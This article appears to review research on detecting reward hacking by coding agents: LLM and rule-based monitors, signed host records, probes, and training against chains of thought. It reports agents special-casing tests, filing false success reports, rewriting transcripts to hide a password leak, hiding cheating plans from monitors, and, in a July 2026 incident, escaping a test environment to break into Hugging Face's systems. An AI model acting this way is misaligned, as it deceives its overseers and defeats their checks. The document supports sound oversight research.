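But only 12 of the 308 submissions contained reward hacking, which is too few to rank the better models. The human reviewer also looked only at flagged runs, apart from some spot checks, so a cheat that every detector missed would normally be counted as honest. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in large projects, and Zhong and colleagues found that language models were worse at detecting it there.

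GPT-5 missed two cheats, both on a problem with an incorrect test. It had the problem and the code but not the tests, so code that an agent had written to satisfy the incorrect test looked like an honest mistake. Giving it the tests might have helped.

More information can also mislead a reviewer. Hu and colleagues asked language models to accept or reject code before delivery. The models blocked most hacks, but most of the models accepted more hacks when also shown that the code had passed the weak evaluator. The pass was worthless as evidence because the hack had produced it. The reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

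### How a missed cheat can spread

Undetected cheating does more harm when other agents learn from the code. Hu and colleagues first trained small models on documents about the testing environment, then rewarded them for passing the weak evaluator, and the models learned to cheat. The team then gave these models' passing programs to other models as examples for new problems.

One of the cheating models mostly used the configuration-file trick. After seeing ten of that model's programs, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its own submissions, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

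In a chain, each agent's passing programs become examples for the next agent. While hacks are still rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing programs by about

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of those examples is a hack, and u is the chance that it passes when none of them is a hack. If R is above 1, hacks become more common.

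Suppose k is 5 and θ is 0.06. On hard problems where u is 0.2, R is 1.5, so hacks spread. On easier problems where u is 0.6, R is 0.5, so they die out. This fits the experiments, where honest programs generally diluted the hacks across the full set of problems, but on the hard problems hacks persisted for several models.

A reviewer that blocks 80% of hacks and accepts all honest code would lower R on the hard problems from 1.5 to 0.3. If it also rejected half of the honest code, fewer honest examples would remain to dilute the hacks and R would be 0.6, which is still low enough to stop the spread.

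### Fixed rules and a language model on the same cheats

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) compares fixed rules applied to a host record with a language model on the same cheats. It is a small preprint whose only author also wrote the tool that signs the records.

Ghosh used the impossible contest problems from ImpossibleBench, which an agent can pass only by cheating. Each agent worked in an isolated container with no network access. A program outside the container logged and signed every tool call, and the operating system counted network packets. After the container stopped, the host copied the files and ran the problem's original, correct tests, which the agent never saw.

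These hidden tests identify every cheat on an impossible task, so Ghosh used them as an answer key rather than as one of the detectors.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. Another nine cheats came from runs where the prompt said an AI reviewer would read the transcript. All 55 cheats used special-casing, and no model passed a task whose tests contradicted each other.

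Ghosh then ran the detectors on these 55 cheats and on 202 honest passes from the original versions of the tasks:

| Detector | What it read | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Language model | Final report and list of changed files | 55 of 55 | 4 of 202 |
| Language model | Final report only | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Fixed rules | Host record | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
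| Keyword search | Full record | 13 of 55 | 10 of 202 |

The fixed rules checked for signs such as changed test files, attempts to use the network and test values copied into the solution. They missed special cases that contained no copied values. In the marks function, for instance, an agent could special-case [90, 80, 70] by checking whether the marks add up to 240. A search for 90, 80 and 70 in the code would find nothing, but a programmer reading it would wonder why 240 was there.

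The rules did much better on 140 cheats that Ghosh scripted, catching 119. The language model caught all 140. Many of the scripted cheats copied test values or changed test files, which the rules were designed to detect. A detector's score on scripted cheats can therefore be a poor guide to how well it catches real ones.

Fixed rules can also flag too many runs. In Kim and colleagues' study, rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs as possible reward hacking. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many of these the language models upheld, but all are small. Many of the flagged agents had searched the project's history, which programmers often do to find out when a bug appeared. The same command can return an older version of the code, which is ordinary debugging, or the later fix, which is cheating, so somebody has to check what it returned.

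In Ghosh's study, the honest passing runs that the language model and the fixed rules flagged contained something unusual, such as an attempt to install a package. But even a low rate of such flags matters when cheating is rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a detector that catches all 10 and also flags 2.5% of the honest runs would flag about 35 runs, of which about 25 would be honest.

### Why the final report was enough

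The language model caught all 55 cheats, whether it read the final report or the full record. Ghosh had predicted that it would catch far fewer from the final report. The fixed rules had the host record and still missed half of the cheats. Both results count against the simple claim that more trace means better detection.

The reports were so useful because all 55 described the special case. After each task, the harness prompted the agent to tell the user "what you changed, why, and anything they should know". One Sonnet report described code that returned a fixed answer for a certain input even though the agent's own calculation gave a different one.

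Agents rarely mentioned the special case before the harness asked for a report. Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats, and Haiku mentioned it in two of its three. Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text before that request, so a reviewer relying on their unprompted messages would have had almost nothing to read.

Gomez found a similar gap between what agents noticed and what they reported. Agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but did so in their submitted answers in only 213. When agents had a dedicated tool for reporting problems, they identified the actual defect in 153 of the 154 reports they filed.

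Ghosh's experiment couldn't show any benefit from the full record because the reports alone gave a perfect score. It also gives little evidence about agents that lie. Many agents in OverclaimBench falsely reported a complete review, and a detector that read only their reports would have accepted those claims. Ghosh's request also invited the agent to disclose problems, and it came after the agent had passed the tests. An agent might disclose less if it could lose the reward by answering honestly.

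The record of an agent's actions can also mislead when read without the agent's report. In an early pilot with a small model, Ghosh labelled runs using only the agent's actions. Nine runs looked like false claims of success because the agent had edited a contradictory test and then said it was done, but the agent had mentioned the edit in all nine reports.

### What only the host record contained

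The host record still contained events missing from the reports and the finished files. In three runs, Sonnet disabled the impossible test, ran the rest and then restored the original. Comparing the test file before and after the run would have shown no change. Only one of the three runs ended in a cheat, so the edit alone didn't prove cheating. The agent might have disabled the test to check whether the rest of its code worked.

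In five of 40 Sonnet runs in a later pilot, the agent's first command wrote both the code and a report that the tests had passed, before any test had run. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected the report each time. Only the operating system's packet count revealed one attempt to use the network. The language model flagged neither the early reports nor the attempt to use the network, but it caught the one special-casing cheat, which the fixed checks missed.

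The fixed checks also had faults. At first they detected only one of the five early reports. In addition, when a command ran the tests and then printed a file, the checks used the exit code of the whole command as the test result, so they counted failed tests as passed if the printing succeeded. Ghosh found and corrected this fault only after the pilot.

Ghosh recommends giving the host record to a language model instead of replacing the model with rules. The record's packet count is better evidence of a network attempt than the model's guess, but the model is better than rules at recognising that a strange condition in the code exists only to satisfy a test.

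### Why the agent must not be able to change the record

A record is good evidence only if the agent couldn't have written or altered it. Suppose 20% of runs involve cheating, an unaltered log always reveals it, and honest runs always have clean logs. If agents can't change their logs, a clean log rules out cheating. If half of the cheating agents clean up their logs, the chance that a run with a clean log involved cheating is

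(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

If every cheating agent produces a log with no evidence of cheating, the chance that an agent with such a log cheated is 20%, the same as before anyone read the log. A log that does contain evidence of cheating is still useful, because an agent has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

Ghosh demonstrated the problem with scripts that stood in for agents. One script read a planted password, sent it over the network and left this out of its report. A simple keyword detector caught this in the transcript. A second script did the same but then rewrote the transcript, and the detector found nothing. The copy outside the container still contained the steps missing from the rewritten transcript.

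The demonstration shows that an agent could do this, but not how often real agents would. In the 40-run pilot, the agent could have edited its own transcript but never opened the folder containing it. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Signing the record makes later changes detectable. When Ghosh deleted the hidden steps from the signed copy, the signature check failed. An unsigned copy outside the container was just as useful for catching the cheats, but someone could later have changed it undetected. Outsiders still have to trust that Ghosh kept the signing keys out of the agent's reach.

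Telling an agent that its session is recorded can also discourage cheating. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks under the ordinary prompt and on 6 when the prompt added "This session is recorded." It cheated on 1 when the added sentence told it not to special-case tests. That sentence didn't mention an observer, so an expectation of being caught may not explain the drop in cheating.

In another experiment, Ghosh tested whether the agent would move its cheating to where it thought nobody was watching. Sonnet had an extra tool that the prompt falsely described as unrecorded. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and never used that tool to write the cheat. These prompt comparisons included only Sonnet. Ghosh also warns that such notices might stop working if training rewards a model for ignoring them.

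## Does training on traces teach agents to make them look right?

A trace is good evidence of how an agent works as long as the agent gains nothing by changing it. Once a developer rewards traces that look right, training makes such traces more likely, whether they come from careful work or from cheating that the monitor doesn't recognise.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a model passes its tests in 1,000 runs and cheats in 200 of them, and a monitor catches 90% of the cheats. The developer penalises the cheats that the monitor catches until the model stops using those methods. If nothing else changes, this is the result:

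| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passing runs | 1,000 | 820 |
| Cheats | 200 (20%) | 20 (2.4%) |
| Cheats the monitor catches | 180 | 0 |

The model now cheats much less, but the monitor, which used to catch nine cheats in ten, now catches none. A developer who relies on it would conclude that the cheating has stopped. The remaining cheats still earn the full reward, and further training could make them more common.

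*The Verification Horizon* argues that training on traces will inevitably teach agents to make them look right, because every check only approximates what people want, and with enough training a model will find where the two differ. How soon that happens seems to depend a lot on which record the developer rewards.

### What can be false in a good-looking record

A record can look right and still mislead in three ways. In these examples, an agent has to repair the faulty marks function and leaves the fault in place:

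| What is false | Example | What would expose it | Has it been seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | The agent writes "I corrected the total", but the code special-cases one list | The code or the trajectory | Yes, including as a result of training |
| Evidence the agent wrote | A results file lists three passed tests, but no test ran | A host record | Yes, but not as a known result of rewarding traces |
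| The relevance of real steps | The agent runs the tests and ignores the failure | A check on whether the step affected the work | Only predicted as a result of training |

The file reviews showed that agents often give false descriptions. Fabricated evidence is rarer in these studies, and the closest case is the early test reports in Ghosh's pilot.

A host record doesn't help when the steps are real but irrelevant. The tests did run, and the record of them is accurate.

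### Paying for good habits

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, proposes a scoring scheme that could reward an agent for working the way a careful programmer does:

| Pattern in the trajectory | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two searches or file reads before the first edit | +0.10 |
| At least one edit | +0.15 |
| A test run within five steps after an edit | +0.25 |
| Submitting the work | +0.10 |
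| A test run before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Five edits in a row | −0.15 |
| A first edit with no earlier search or file read | −0.05 |

Running a test before editing is a good habit because the failure helps to locate the fault. But the scheme looks only at the types of action and their order, so a pointless test run also earns the 0.10. Compare two agents working on the marks function:

- Agent A opens the file, notices `marks[1:]`, corrects it, runs the tests and submits. It earns 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.50.
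- Agent B opens two unrelated files, runs the tests, ignores the failure, adds a comment to the function, runs the tests again and submits. It earns 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.70, the highest possible score.

If the developer also gives 1 point for passing the tests, A gets 1.50 and B gets 0.70, so the real repair still scores higher. But on a hard task where every attempt fails the tests, the other points alone determine which attempt training reinforces.

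The claim that an agent would learn B's routine is an inference, since Oderinwale did not train a model on the scheme. Oderinwale presents it as an illustration and calls the point values relatively arbitrary.

Oderinwale scored existing trajectories from nine agents, and the scores had little relation to success. Claude 4 solved the most issues (59.0%) but had the second-lowest score, 0.345. Agentless, which takes every issue through the same fixed sequence of steps, had the highest score, 0.600, but solved 40.7%. Claude 4 may have scored low partly because the scheme recorded no test runs soon after its edits. Claude 4 does much of its work through shell commands and may have run tests there that the scheme didn't recognise.

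### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

There is better evidence that training can spoil a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model for reward hacking on coding tasks. Monitoring worked far better with access to the model's reasoning than with only its actions and outputs.

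They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, which penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. A little of this training made the model more capable and reduced its cheating, but after too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate and no longer revealed the plan in its reasoning.

OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's reasoning in training. Its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. The post also reports that OpenAI accidentally broke this policy in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the graders saw the reasoning.

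OpenAI found no clear sign that these models had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in an outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. The company reported that about 8% of the chains of thought reached the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

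These accidents fit the finding that a small amount of pressure may do little damage. They also show that a rule against rewarding a record is hard to follow, even for companies that want to.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning but still have them penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. OpenAI therefore accepts training against cheating, as long as the penalty doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning.

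Hiding a model's reasoning from graders is useful only if the model reasons in writing. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that some safety researchers think GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

### Reading the model's internal states

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called its internal states, for each token as it writes. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers. A model can leave a confession out of its reasoning by choosing other words, but it can't control its internal states as directly, so a probe may be harder to fool.

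In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when Qwen3-8B was cheating on programming contest problems. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the training examples. One version of the probe scores every token and averages the eight highest scores.

The labels count an attempted cheat as cheating even if it failed. The team also trained other detectors on successful cheats only. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, most of these detectors rated attempted cheats as more honest than honest work. A penalty based on these detectors would have encouraged failed cheating.

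The team then used the probe in training, with the reward

reward = R − λψ

Here R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is the probe's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The results depend heavily on λ. These figures come from 60 problems that the model had not trained on:

| Weight λ | Cheating share of passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
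|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A small penalty does not prevent cheating, even though the probe detects it. With λ at 0.5, cheating passes had an average probe score of 0.88 during training, so a typical cheat still received a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56. A typical failing attempt had a probe score of 0.16 and received −0.08, so cheating brought a much higher reward than failing. With λ at 10, a cheat with a probe score of 0.88 would receive −7.8.

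In every setting with λ at 2 or 10, the penalty reduced the cheating share from 82–91% to 1–5%. As in the Qwen team's training with a monitor, the total pass rate fell while honest passes rose. The table's figures imply a total pass rate of about 45% without a penalty and 28% with the strongest one.

### How the cheating was measured

In the Qwen team's study, the monitor that supplied the penalty was also used to classify passes as clean. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-5.4 judge the passing solutions. They gave it the problem, the visible tests, the code, and the code's output on six of twelve hidden tests.

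The judge isn't fully independent of the probe, because the probe was trained on GPT-5.4's labels. Both might therefore miss a cheat that looks honest to GPT-5.4.

The hidden tests are a better check. Without a penalty, 3–6% of attempts passed the visible tests, looked honest to the judge and passed the hidden tests. With λ at 2 or 10, the figure was 16–17%. So the model solved more problems, and didn't only get better at looking honest. But more than a third of the visible-test passes that the judge called honest failed a hidden test. Those may be ordinary mistakes or cheats that the judge missed.

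### Did the probe keep working?

A detector's AUC is the chance that it gives a random cheat a higher score than a random honest solution. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On the model's own passing solutions, the main probe's AUC was about 0.95 in the second half of the standard 120 training steps. In longer runs, it was 0.89 up to step 240 and 0.98 from there to step 360. These figures are uncertain because the model rarely cheated by then. The first is based on only 36 cheats.

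This evidence is stronger because the training was long enough to defeat a simpler detector, which looked only at the words in the finished files. That detector seemed to work well as a penalty at first, but by step 240 its AUC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually rated cheats as more honest than honest solutions. It missed 339 of 344 cheats, and 46% of the passing solutions in this later part of training were cheats, though most came from a few runs.

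The model still cheated by special-casing tests, but the comments that used to reveal the cheating were mostly gone from its code.

It may also be possible to avoid this without reading internal states. Another detector used 22 features of the code and tests, such as whether the expected outputs appeared in the program. With this detector as the penalty, only 1.2% of passing solutions between steps 140 and 240 were cheats, and the detector's AUC was 0.98. Cheating programs can easily leave out comments, but they usually need to contain the answers they copy.

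### How far the result goes

The small model and short training runs limit the conclusion. Each training step used eight attempts at one problem, for a total of 960 attempts in a standard run and 2,880 in the longest. A large model in a long training run would have many more chances to find a cheat that the probe misses.

The model also had little reason to hide its cheating at the start. Its instructions were to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and they allowed it to recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. When the team removed this permission, the model cheated in 0.9% of attempts instead of 22%. In the original data, 93% of the cheating solutions mentioned the shortcut in a comment. The probe was therefore trained mostly on open cheating, and might do worse on a model that had learned to cheat against its instructions.

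Jiang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool the probe. They cite earlier work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that reinforcement learning can encourage a model to evade a monitor of its internal states. HackTrace therefore shows that training against a monitor doesn't always ruin it quickly, but it doesn't show that the monitor would keep working if a much larger model were trained against it.

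### When a penalty hits honest work

The same experiments show how a false alarm can do more harm in training than in an audit. For comparison, the team asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?", added the answer "Yes", and used a probe to read the model's internal states at that point. One version of this probe gave high scores to some honest solutions.

With λ at 10, the average penalty on an honest passing solution reached 1.99, while the reward for passing was only 1. Over ten longer runs, honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts at step 120 to 2.2% at step 360. By then, 90% of attempts ended with an empty solution file.

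None of the ten models cheated on the test problems at step 360, so the cheating rate alone would have made the training look completely successful. A better-trained version of the probe, with more complete labels, avoided most of the damage. Models trained with it still gave honest passing solutions in 26.2% of attempts late in training.

### The case for training against a monitor

If a developer detects cheating but leaves it out of the reward, training keeps reinforcing it. In the HackTrace experiments, models trained this way cheated in more than four-fifths of their passing solutions. Penalizing detected cheating also helped the models learn the task, since they wrote more programs that passed the hidden tests. A developer who keeps the monitor out of training gives up these gains to protect a monitor that detects cheating but doesn't change the model.

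Training on traces may be worthwhile even if it makes the monitor less accurate. In the opening example, the cheating rate fell from 20% to 2.4%, although the monitor ended up catching nothing. For a coding tool whose mistakes are easy to fix, users would probably prefer the model that cheats less.

### The case for keeping the monitor out of the reward

The main argument for using a monitor only in audits is that developers need to know when something has gone wrong. If the monitor has influenced the reward, they can't tell from a clean report whether the model stopped cheating or now cheats in ways the monitor can't detect. This matters most for rare and serious misbehaviour, where one missed case could do more harm than many small cheats.

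Audits also let reviewers correct the monitor's mistakes. A reviewer who finds that an alarm was false can ignore it, but if the alarm was used in training, the model has already learned from it. Developers who discover cheating in an audit can still close the leak in the test environment, improve the tests or discard the model.

These responses can also make the monitor somewhat less reliable. If a company trains eight versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it may choose the one whose cheats the monitor misses. But choosing one of eight versions reveals at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the monitor, while a training reward can reveal more with every attempt. Using a monitor for occasional decisions should therefore reduce its reliability much more slowly than training on its output does.

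The evidence supports keeping written reasoning out of the reward more strongly than it supports keeping every trace out. A model can change what it writes about a cheat without changing the cheat itself, and this has happened in training. Penalties based on the code or the agent's actions are harder to avoid with words alone. OpenAI's guidelines make roughly this distinction, but the same model produces both the reasoning and the actions, so training on one could still affect the other.

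### A second monitor and updated checks

One compromise is to train against one monitor and keep another out of the reward. The word-based detector missed nearly all the cheats, but the HackTrace probe, which had no influence on those models' training, flagged 96% of them. A developer who watched both would have noticed the disagreement.

The second monitor has to rely on different evidence, because two detectors that read the same comments would both have failed when the comments disappeared. OpenAI uses several kinds of evidence to monitor its own training runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes read the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before alerting a person.

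OpenAI tested this system on the recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what it had to catch.

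Developers can also update the checks during training, as the Qwen team did. But if they penalize everything the second monitor flags, they are in effect training the model against that monitor as well. They then need a new monitor, or people who review a random sample of runs, to find what both monitors miss.

### Rewarding effects instead of steps

A developer can also reward a step for what it achieved rather than for happening at all. In Oderinwale's scheme, the 0.10 for an early test run could require that the test fail before the edit and pass afterwards. Agent B would then earn nothing for its early run, because the fault is still there at the end. Agent A would earn nothing for this either, since it never ran an early test, but an agent that ran one only for show would no longer gain an advantage over it.

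The agent must not be able to write or change the test that determines its reward. Otherwise it could write a test that checks whether a certain file exists, run it, create the file and run it again. The test would fail and then pass, even though the agent hadn't repaired the marks function. SWE-MILE avoids this by measuring progress with protected tests in a separate copy of the project.

Rewarding effects misses the same problems as checking outputs, because an agent can also turn a failing test into a passing one by special-casing it or copying a fix. To penalise copying, a developer still has to look at the trajectory.
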